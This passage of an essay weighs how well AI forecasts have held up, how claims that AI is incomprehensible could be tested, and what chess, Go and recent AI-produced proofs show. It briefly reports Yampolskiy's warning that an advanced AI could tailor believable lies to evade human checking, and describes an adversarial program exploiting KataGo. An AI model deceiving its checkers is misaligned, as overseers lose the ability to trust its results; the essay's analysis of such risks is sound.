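The site says it picks "the loudest" predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often such people are right. Altman's prediction was also hard to get wrong, because he wrote that the first agents "may" join the workforce, and some companies were using agents by then. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that listeners should have expected something predicted in six months to take six to 18. This correction is useful for short forecasts, but nobody knows whether it works for long ones.

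Few people predicted AI's recent progress in mathematics, but Todd credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with doing so in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". With so many people making predictions, somebody was likely to be right, so one success is weak evidence that Schmidt's judgement is good in general.

The most detailed of the fast forecasts is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It describes month by month how AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Todd reports that when the group compared the scenario with events, it found progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. After 18 months, the world had reached roughly the point that the scenario placed between 12½ and 16 months in. The scenario was therefore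 too fast, but Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. However, the group graded its own forecast, and forecasters who score themselves tend to be generous, as Kurzweil was.

The scenario underestimated how fast revenue would grow. It predicted that the leading AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's annual rate that month was about $65 billion.

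Scenarios are also hard to score. *AI 2027* describes the course of events that Kokotajlo's group thought most likely, but the group's median date for superintelligence was later than 2027. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely single year while giving it a probability of only 0.15. Her forecast would not be refuted if superintelligence failed to arrive that year, and even a scenario that came true in every detail would reflect luck as well as insight.

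The story's events so far were also the easy ones to predict, because up to 2026 it mostly extends existing trends. From 2027 it depends on AI speeding up AI research by a large factor, so accuracy over the first 18 months is weak evidence that the next 18 will be accurate.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on output or employment by now, and he finds none. This was easy to predict, because large changes in either are rare over two years. The lack of large effects is also compatible with rapid progress in AI. If people use AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks and it saves them a quarter of the time on each, they save about 1.4 per cent of their working time. Economists would struggle to distinguish the effect of that saving from the growth in an ordinary good year.

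The panel's experts expect AI use to grow, and their median forecast is that AI will assist in 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030. Most of the panel's forecasts are still far more modest than statements by the heads of AI companies that superintelligence will arrive soon.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd gives several reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 he could see that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he couldn't tell whether this would last. He often predicted a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate.

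Expecting a return to the older trend is usually sensible, since an unusually good year is often partly luck. But a halfway figure is a poor way to express doubt about which trend will hold. Suppose a quantity will double in the next year if the old trend returns and grow eightfold if the new one continues. A forecaster who says "fourfold" will be wrong by a factor of two either way. She would be more honest to give each outcome its own probability and assign little to the values in between. Her average error might be no smaller, but anyone relying on the forecast would know to prepare for eightfold growth.

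Todd also misread low scores. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can be as large a step as one from 10 to 20. Early in an S-shaped curve, progress multiplies the score instead of adding to it. One way to model the whole curve is to let the odds of success, s/(1 − s) for a score s, grow by the same factor in each period. Suppose a score goes from 2 to 4 per cent in six months. The odds have then grown by a factor of 2.04. Compare this with adding 2 points every six months:

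| Years after the 4% score | Adding 2 points each half-year | Multiplying the odds by 2.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 15% |
| 2 | 12% | 42% |
| 4 | 20% | 93% |

The two forecasts start from the same pair of scores and are only 7 points apart after a year. A forecaster who sees scores on a benchmark stay below 5 per cent for a year may conclude that it is too hard for current methods, just before scores rise steeply. A forecaster may also overestimate future scores, because two low scores are very little data for estimating a growth rate. If the true scores were 2.5 and 3.5 per cent, the odds grew by a factor of only 1.4, and the score after four years would be about 36 per cent.

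Todd's third mistake was to expect that finding something new would be much harder than solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath. Trends in benchmark scores could not have shown him how much harder it was. Dreyfus's doubt about counting moves and Hofstadter's guess about chess and poetry were also judgments about difficulty. People judge a task's difficulty by what it demands of humans, but machines often do the task differently.

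Ambiguous milestones add further errors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some of them estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. The two dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks, but the difference in wording moved the forecast by 69 years.

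It is also unclear how firmly people hold such dates. A year earlier, the answer to the question about tasks had been 2060. Since the forecast moved 13 years in one year, and shifts by 69 years with a change of wording, planners can conclude little more from it than that researchers consider the event likely this century.

### From two years to twenty

Nearly all the recent scores come from forecasts of one to four years, and skill at that range does not extend much further into the future. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. That is an impressive advantage, but only of eight months. AI systems have recently caught up with the superforecasters,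 and one won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026, but all the contest's questions came due within months.

Small disagreements about speed also produce enormous differences in long-range forecasts. Suppose one forecaster thinks some measure of AI doubles every four months, and another thinks it doubles every seven. After two years their forecasts differ by a factor of six, and people can check which was closer. After twenty years they would differ by a factor of 55 million. Neither forecaster would expect the doubling to continue that long, so their twenty-year forecasts must depend mainly on what they think will interrupt it, which the two-year result doesn't test.

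Someone who forecast 2026 correctly may deserve more trust about 2046 than someone who didn't, since she probably understood something about what drives progress. FRI checked whether short-term accuracy was related to long-term forecasts in its tournament, which also asked about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The participants who forecast the first three years most accurately did not give higher or lower estimates of that risk than the others.

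## How a claim of incomprehensibility can and cannot be tested

Anyone can check a forecast that an AI will win a gold medal in mathematics by 2025, but nobody can test the claim that a system is beyond human understanding until somebody says what would count against it. Popper read laws of nature as prohibitions, and people can read this claim the same way by listing the events it rules out.

| Sense of the claim | What it rules out |
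|---|---|
| Unpredictable in its actions | Anyone naming the system's next steps more often than simple guessing would |
| Unpredictable in its outcomes | Anyone giving probabilities for the broad results that score better over many cases than past frequencies do |
| Incomprehensible in practice | Anyone understanding the system with the time, tools and explanations people now have |
| Incomprehensible in principle | Anyone ever understanding it, with any tools |

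An examiner can check the first two rows by scoring predictions, but for the last two she must first decide what counts as understanding. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009) that understanding is an ability, not a sensation. A person who understands a pump can say what would happen if a valve stuck, repair some of its faults and explain it to others. The more of these things she can do, the better she understands the pump, so a test of understanding needs a pass mark.

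### Why feeling that one understands is no measure

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
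3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Participants' ratings of their own knowledge fell. In the version Ylikoski describes, they gave a new rating after each stage, and many were shocked by their own ignorance. They overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. Gaviria and Corredor put the drop in ratings at 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average first rating was higher than about 69 per cent of the later ones.

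The participants' first ratings may have correctly reflected how well they could use a device, but even then the ratings did not measure their knowledge of the mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. For example, someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves.

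People also sometimes understand a thing without feeling that they do, as Ylikoski notes, so an expert who says that an AI system baffles her might still pass a test on it.

Explanations written by AI can raise people's confidence without adding much to their knowledge. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict the yes-or-no answers of the language model GPT-4, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance.

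### Predicting the system on new cases

*ConSim* (2025) uses a three-phase prediction test in which the examiner describes the task, shows examples of what the system did, and then asks for predictions on new examples. A language model makes the predictions, which saves time. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can make predictions without using the explanation, and its success would not show that a human understands the system.

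The pass mark should be higher than a person could expect to score without understanding the system. If a system approves 70 per cent of loan applications, someone who always predicts "approve" will be right about 140 times in 200. The pass mark could be 152, which that person would reach by luck less than one time in twenty. The examiner also has to include cases in which the system makes mistakes, because people who know the right answer can otherwise predict the system's answer without knowing how it works. For example, anyone who can add can predict a calculator's answers.

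The examiner can also let people answer "I can't tell", as *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes. The paper separately measures how often people's predictions are right and how wide a range of cases an explanation lets them predict. Someone who predicts only 20 of the 200 loan decisions and gets 19 right has learned something accurate about a small part of the system.

If people fail a test of predicting a system's actions, those actions are unpredictable to them, given what they were able to study. They might still understand the system, as meteorologists understand weather they can't forecast. Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction implies that people are certain to fail at some predictions if the system plays chess better than any human. Successful prediction doesn't establish understanding either, since people can often predict things they don't understand.

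### Checking results without being able to produce them

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct with one multiplication. To test whether people can check a system's results, an examiner mixes correct results with wrong ones and asks people who could not have produced the results to accept or reject each one.

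To set a pass mark, the examiner needs to know both how often a person judges results correctly and how often they accept wrong ones. If 90 per cent of the results are correct, a person who accepts everything is right 90 per cent of the time but catches no errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) therefore reports wrong acceptances separately from accuracy. People who were unsure whether they could solve a problem seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short account of how it was produced. Arguments for and against the answer helped them more.

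The examiner also needs to plant many errors, because a checker who misses one error in eight will still catch all of 20 planted errors about 7 per cent of the time. Even a long test may be too easy. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to the people it deals with, and the errors an honest examiner plants may be much easier to find than those lies.

If people could not check a system's results, they would have to take them on trust, at least until they had better tools. This matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the results, but it is little evidence of whether people could understand them. Being able to check the results is little evidence of that either, because people can check a proof without seeing why its theorem is true.

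### Learning the method

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes three standards for machine learning that the AI researcher Donald Michie set in 1988. A *weak* learner gets better at predicting as it receives more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

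The computer scientists Lun Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write Michie's highest standard as a difference between two average scores:

E = (score after studying the machine's explanation) − (score after studying only examples).

The examiner randomly assigns people to the two groups, gives both a short time to study, then takes the material away and tests them on new cases. In Ai and colleagues' trial, people chose the first measurement to make on a circuit with one faulty part. A good choice rules out about half the possible faulty parts whatever the result. If eight parts are equally likely to be faulty, a measurement that divides them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that separates a single part from the other seven gives 0.54 bits on average. The participants then looked for a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered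 list, tasks where the same strategy works but memorised circuits would not have helped.

To pass, E must be above zero by more than chance would explain. This is a low standard, since one useful tip may be enough to meet it. A more informative figure is the share of the gap between people and the machine that the explanation closes. If people who study alone score 50, people who study the explanation score 60 and the machine scores 95, the explanation closes 10 of the 45 points, or 22 per cent.

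A failed test shows that a particular explanation did not help particular learners in the time they had. The explanation may be at fault. In Ai and colleagues' trial, machine-written explanations gave no advantage over studying alone, although AI judges had rated them highly. Short explanations by experts did help the participants who were better at the task to begin with. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) had earlier studied simple two-player games. People did better than those who taught themselves when the explanations they received fell within a "cognitive window", a limit on what learners can take in, and worse when the explanations fell outside it.

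### Answering "what if" questions from a shorter explanation

The examiner shows people one case, the system's answer and an explanation, then changes the case and asks them what the system would do. Among other changes, Hong and Roth replaced "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" with a question about a sports car. For Yampolskiy's mortgage system, the examiner might ask whether the decision would change if the applicant earned 10 per cent more.

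An explanation passes the test if people answer more accurately with it than without it, and if it is much shorter than the system's full working. Without the second condition, a complete copy of the system would pass, because people could get every answer by running it. The examiner should also choose the changes before seeing the explanation. Hong and Roth's participants, given explanations, were right 84 per cent of the time for one kind of change and only 40 per cent for another, so an examiner who chose afterwards could pick changes that favoured a particular result.

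This test can expose a wrong explanation of a right answer. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives an example from the 1690s, when Isaac Newton was asked which of three outcomes was the most probable: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that the first was the most likely. The three chances are about 0.67, 0.62 and 0.60. But he also gave an explanation in words that did not depend on how often a die shows a six. If the dice are loaded so that a six comes up a quarter of the time, the chances become 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, and the first outcome is the least likely. Anyone who used Newton's explanation to predict the most likely outcome with these loaded dice would have been wrong.

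If people fail the test, nobody has yet given them a short explanation that works. Such an explanation may not exist, as Yampolskiy argues is true of some decisions, or the one they received may have left out whatever the examiner changed. Several of Hong and Roth's participants had this second problem and could not tell whether the stated reasons still applied.

### What one success and many failures show

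If one person learns to use the method behind a result and can answer varied "what if" questions about it, then the claim that no human can understand the result is false, even if many people failed before her. No number of failures can prove the claim, because the next person might succeed.

Failures still count as evidence, and Bayes' rule gives their weight. Suppose that an observer starts with a probability of 0.2 that a result is incomprehensible in principle. If it is, experts will certainly fail to understand it this year. If it isn't, she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that they will fail anyway, because the problem is hard. After a year of failure, her probability should be

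0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.2 / 0.76 ≈ 0.26.

A year of failure has raised her probability by only six percentage points, because she expected the experts to fail in either case. If nobody tries, the chance of failure is 1 whether or not the result is comprehensible, so her probability should stay at 0.2. Hanson complained that belief in unknowability stops clever people from trying. If he was right, many of the failures that seem to support the belief are not evidence for it.

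Longer runs of failure are stronger evidence that a result is incomprehensible, but how much stronger depends on what the observer assumes about comprehensible results. She might think that experts have the same 0.7 chance of failing to understand any such result each year. Or she might think that half of these results are fairly easy, with a 0.5 chance of failure each year, and half are hard, with a 0.9 chance. Under both assumptions, the chance of failure in the first year is 0.7.

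| Years of failure | Probability of incomprehensibility if the chance of failure is always 0.7 | Probability if half the comprehensible results are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 20 | Over 0.99 | 0.80 |

The second assumption is more realistic. An easy result would almost certainly have been found within ten years, so after ten years of failure the plausible explanations are that the result is hard or that it is impossible. Another year of failure does little to show which is true.

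How strongly a success counts against incomprehensibility also depends on the test. Suppose people have a 0.05 chance of passing by luck or memory if the result is incomprehensible, and a 0.3 chance of passing if it is comprehensible. If the initial probability that the result is incomprehensible is 0.2, one pass lowers it to 0.04. A second pass on fresh questions would lower it much further.

To be testable, the claim must also specify what is incomprehensible. Yampolskiy writes that "certain decisions" of advanced systems are incomprehensible, without saying which. If people explain one decision, or a thousand, he can say he meant others. Explaining a single move would refute "no human will ever understand this move," but refuting "there are moves that no human will ever understand" would require explaining every move the system could make.

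### Versions that no test can reach

Some versions of the claim say that machines will one day surpass human understanding but give no date, so no year in which people still understand their machines counts against them. In 1993 Vinge gave dates for superhuman intelligence, but in his 1998 replies he expected it to become plausible if progress went on "for another few years". He named symptoms to watch for, such as lasting unemployment caused by technology and very large programs that engineers would best describe in biological terms. People can look for both, but these symptoms would be signs that superhuman machines were coming and would not show whether anyone could understand them.

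Other versions of the claim can't be tested because their proponents can dismiss any counterexample. A person may say that nobody can understand a truly advanced system and, when somebody does understand one, reply that it was not truly advanced. This makes the claim true by definition. She can make the claim testable by defining "advanced" beforehand, for example as a chess rating 500 points above the best human's. Deutsch's optimism about human understanding needs a similar fix, since he can attribute every failure to missing ideas or lack of interest.

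A claim that AI is incomprehensible does not distinguish AI from other things if nobody can meet the standard for understanding. Yampolskiy requires complete understanding and insists that there is a "huge difference" between understanding something and almost understanding it. But Shiffrin and colleagues argue that scientists' understanding is rarely or never complete, even of something as ordinary as fitting a straight line to data. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, adds that complete understanding of a phenomenon would require knowing every variable and condition involved. By that standard, glass and water are beyond human understanding too.

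The hardest claim to test is that there are truths nobody could recognise as truths. An examiner can't set questions about a truth she can't state, or mark answers she can't tell from nonsense. Some such truths would have visible effects, and only those would give people something to test. For example, if a system kept winning a game for a reason no human could understand, people could see it win and test whether anyone could learn its method.

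### Whether an untestable claim deserves any probability

An untestable claim may still be true. The number of trilobites alive at a given moment 400 million years ago was either odd or even. Nobody will ever find out which, but "even" deserves a probability of about 0.5. A defender of Vinge can likewise argue that there may be truths beyond human understanding, even if we can't test for them. Every other animal seems to have limits it cannot notice, and humans are animals too. This analogy doesn't have to be decisive to justify giving the claim some probability.

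This reply is sound, but the analogy doesn't give a probability. It uses other animals as the reference class. Someone else might use the questions that respected thinkers once declared unanswerable, such as what the stars are made of, and reach a much lower probability. That class is also biased, because people remember such declarations mainly when they turn out to be wrong. One reasonable person might settle on 0.05 and another on 0.6, and no experiment would make them agree.

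A probability that rests only on analogy should also stay at its original value. If a new AI result has baffled everyone for a year, that is weak evidence for the testable claim that the result is incomprehensible, as the calculation above shows. It is even weaker evidence about truths that nobody could recognise. A high probability for the general claim does not imply a high probability for a particular case. Someone can consistently give 0.6 to "some truths are beyond every human mind" and 0.01 to "the reason this program made this move is one of them", because a single such truth anywhere would make the general claim true.

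## What superhuman systems in games and mathematics show

Chess is a natural place to look for a move that no human can understand, because programs have beaten the best players for more than twenty years. Programs have since surpassed humans in Go and parts of mathematics too. Experts in all three fields have had time to study what the machines do, so how much they have learned is evidence about both versions of Vinge's claim. If the strong version is right and superhuman minds are unknowable, experts should stay baffled however long they study. If only the mild version is right, they should learn, but slowly and incompletely.

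### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It trained on no human games, so its neural network might have contained nothing a chess player would recognise.

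In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that AlphaZero's neural network carried information about many human chess concepts. They fed the network chess positions and recorded the activity of its artificial neurons. For each concept, such as the safety of the king, they looked for a weighted sum of these activities that matched the concept's value in each position. If the same weights also worked on new positions, the network carried information about the concept. They repeated this for different layers of the network and stages of training to see where and when each concept appeared. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, also compared games by successive versions of the program. He thought it had learned what the pieces are worth, then how to judge the king's safety, and then which attacks would succeed.

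This is evidence against the idea that a superhuman player must rely entirely on concepts foreign to people. But the method can find only concepts that people already have, because researchers must supply the concept's correct value for each position. A weighted sum can also pick up information that the network carries but doesn't use to choose its moves.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

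Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They published the work in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. Their method had four stages:

1. They took complex positions and compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected. A candidate concept was a pattern of activity that was stronger along the preferred line.
2. They used example positions to teach each candidate to a weaker version of the program, and kept it only if the pupil then chose better moves in other positions.
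3. They compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept the concepts that the human games did not seem to contain.
4. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then tried new positions of the same kind.

All four grandmasters did better after studying AlphaZero's moves, which is encouraging but not conclusive. If studying the moves had made no difference and each grandmaster was as likely to do worse as better, all four would improve by luck one time in 16. Practice alone might also have helped, and no comparison group solved the same positions without seeing the moves.

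The grandmasters learned from examples, without an explanation in words. They may have picked up a feel for the right move without being able to say why it was right, as strong players often do. Schut and colleagues also noticed that AlphaZero evaluates a position on the assumption that both sides will play perfectly, whereas a human may prefer a slightly worse move that sets the opponent a difficult problem.

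If the improvement was real, people could understand these concepts, so the strong claim is false of them. It could still be true of others. The second stage discarded whatever the researchers could not teach to a weaker program, and any concepts too hard for people were most likely among those discarded. The mild claim has more support, since learning a few ideas from a program that was already several years old took a specially designed search and some of the best players alive.

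### Endgames without an explanation

The best candidates for incomprehensible chess moves come from a much simpler kind of program, the endgame tablebase, which lists every possible position with a few pieces on the board and the best move in each. Building one takes enormous memory but no judgement. The program that builds it starts from every checkmate and works backwards, marking positions from which one side can force a marked position.

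Seven-piece chess tablebases contain forced wins that take more than 500 moves. For long stretches, neither side seems to be making progress. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through an earlier six-piece win of over 200 moves and wrote that a grandmaster understood the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

People can understand how the tablebase works and check that it is correct, but nobody can explain why a particular move wins except by pointing to the moves that follow. There may be no shorter explanation. If so, this is an example of what Yampolskiy claims about some AI decisions. But the moves come from an exhaustive list, and they are hard to understand because chess is complicated. A system can therefore give incomprehensible answers without being superintelligent, and a superintelligence might find these moves as arbitrary as people do.

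### What Go players learned, and what Go programs missed

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that several professional commentators first took for a mistake but later came to admire. One move can't show whether professionals in general learned anything, so *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, published in *PNAS* in 2023 by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examined 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021.

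Researchers used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each human move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. This required about 58 billion simulated patterns of play, or 10,000 for each human move. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these novel moves became more closely associated with good play.

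Professionals could have improved partly by memorising the openings the programs play most often, which another program would rate highly even if the players didn't understand them. Novelty is some evidence against pure imitation, but a move copied from a program is also new the first time a human plays it in a recorded game. The study covers the whole profession, so unlike the chess experiment, it can't separate the effect of the programs from everything else that changed after 2016. The simplest reading is still that professionals learned something from a stronger player. They have not caught up with the programs, as one would expect from the mild claim.

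People have also found things in Go that the programs missed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by steering it into a type of position that is rare in normal play and that KataGo badly misjudges. The same program lost to ordinary amateurs.

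Its trick was simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur far below the top professionals, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. A spectator who relied on playing strength might have given the program a 0.99 chance of winning each game. Her Brier score would have been about 0.91, far worse than if she had always answered 0.5.

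This result is evidence against treating minds as points on one scale, as the goldfish comparison does. KataGo was far better than Pelrine at Go as people normally play it, but he understood one type of position that it played badly. The result also weakens forecasts based on skill alone, because they assume that a system's future opponents will resemble its past ones, and an opponent looking for a weakness may not. However, people learned of this weakness only because a program found it by playing a huge number of games against KataGo.

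### Proofs that nobody could check by hand

Long before modern AI, mathematicians had to deal with results that people could not fully check. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They assumed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 patterns. For each pattern, they used a computer to show that the map could be replaced with a smaller one, and that any four-colouring of the smaller map could be extended to the original. The smaller map needs only four colours, because the original was the smallest that needed five. The original therefore needs only four colours too, which contradicts the assumption.

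The computer needed over a thousand hours to check the patterns, and no one could repeat its work by hand. Other mathematicians later reduced the number of patterns to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier had the whole proof checked by a program that accepts only valid logical steps. By then there was no reasonable doubt that the theorem was true, but the explanation for why no map needs a fifth colour was still that all 633 patterns pass the check.

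The proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74 per cent of space, was harder to check. Thomas Hales announced it in 1998, with 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. A panel of twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer work. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to put the proof into a form that a computer could check completely. This removed the last doubts that the conjecture was true but added little to anyone's understanding of why it is true.

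In both proofs, people understood the plan and lacked only a grasp of the many individual cases. This fits the mild claim but doesn't support the strong one.

### Results that people absorbed quickly

AI systems produced important new mathematics throughout 2026, and people found some of it easy to follow. In May, an AI system found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that the counterexample used methods from a neighbouring part of number theory that specialists on the problem did not usually use. The mathematician Will Sawin then found a better proof. He could hardly have improved the argument without understanding it, so at least one person understood the result within months.

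The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July. It concerns formulas that take several numbers and return the same number of new ones, using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture says that if a certain quantity calculated from the formulas' rates of change is a constant other than zero, different inputs can never give the same output. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Alpöge and Claude found formulas in three variables that meet this condition but send two different inputs to the same output. Anyone can check this by hand, with enough patience, or with ordinary algebra software, by calculating the constant and putting in the two inputs. Such a counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, even if it doesn't show why the conjecture had seemed plausible for so long.

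### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's September proof about fluids was harder to absorb, though the company could describe its central idea in a few sentences. As Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* recounts, a vortex spirals in towards a point and stretches along its axis. As it shrinks, its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. The forces become enormous but cancel almost exactly, so only a smooth push from outside is needed. About 10,000 AI agents working at once reached the solution in 88 hours. Rewriting it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, whereas the comparable work on the Kepler conjecture took over a decade.

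Mathematicians told NPR that they weren't learning much from the solution. They had hoped for ideas that would help with other problems, and a vivid picture of one vortex doesn't provide those. The later proof by Buckmaster and Alpöge needs no external force. Its Lean version has about 600,000 lines, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released a numerical part of the proof, so outsiders could not yet check all of it.

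OpenAI released its results in October as 722 manuscripts. The company had given a model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. By the time thezvi wrote *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people had edited the write-up of one major result, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it readable. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families of results.

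Some experts could not follow the papers at all. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Bad writing is enough to explain his failure, so it is little evidence that the ideas are too hard for humans. Still, if machines can write hundreds of such papers in the time people take to rewrite one, most of their results may remain incomprehensible in practice.

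More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the AI industry's rush to solve problems. In an open letter, they warned that this rush threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. OpenAI has since promised to pay for workshops on understanding major results produced by AI.

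### The Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest recent case of certainty without understanding. In the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge, the proof's author, admitted that he doesn't fully understand it. He warned that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge but agreed that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

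Much of the argument is easier to follow than its 17 million lines suggest. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three parts:

1. A certain sum over the prime numbers up to x does not rise much above x^(1/2), within suitable ranges of x.
2. The zeta function's zeros control how far such a sum swings. A zero with real part β produces swings of about x^β, so a zero with β above ½ would eventually break the limit in part 1. No such zero can exist.
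3. The zeros come in pairs, with real parts β and 1 − β. If none lies above ½, none lies below it either, and they must all lie on the line β = ½, as Riemann supposed.

For example, when x is a trillion, x^(1/2) is a million. A zero with β = 0.6 would produce swings of roughly 16 million, and the excess would keep growing with x. Mathematicians already understood parts 2 and 3 well. Part 1 is the difficult one. It relies on chains of about √x operations called theta lifts, each of which converts one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude supplied the length of these chains, among other steps.

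Within two weeks, several people had shortened or explained the proof:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Length | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, in Lean | 20 November | 17 million lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses needed for part 1 |
| Sernau and colleagues, readable edition in Lean | 25 November | 300,000 lines | Nothing |
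| Sernau and colleagues, compact edition in Lean | 25 November | 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Holtz's note | 2 December | 6 pages | All of part 1 |

Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues used Claude to shorten the code. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems to help write his guide. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that six separate checking programs accepted the compact edition. Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, had help from ChatGPT with her note, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

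After the shortening, a person could hope to read the whole proof. At one minute per line and 2,000 hours a year, the original would take about 142 years to follow, and the compact edition less than eight months. A compact line may take longer to follow than an ordinary one, but the readable edition would still take only two and a half years. Alpöge had said on 24 November that his code was "full of garbage", and more than 99 per cent of it proved unnecessary the next day. He had also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called this a joke. The length of a first machine proof is clearly a poor guide to how hard its ideas are.

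A shorter program is still not an explanation. By early December people could follow why part 1 implies the Riemann hypothesis, but the only complete proof of part 1 was in code. Two much longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, had appeared in ordinary mathematical language. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, AI did much of the writing, and nobody had independently reviewed either account in full.

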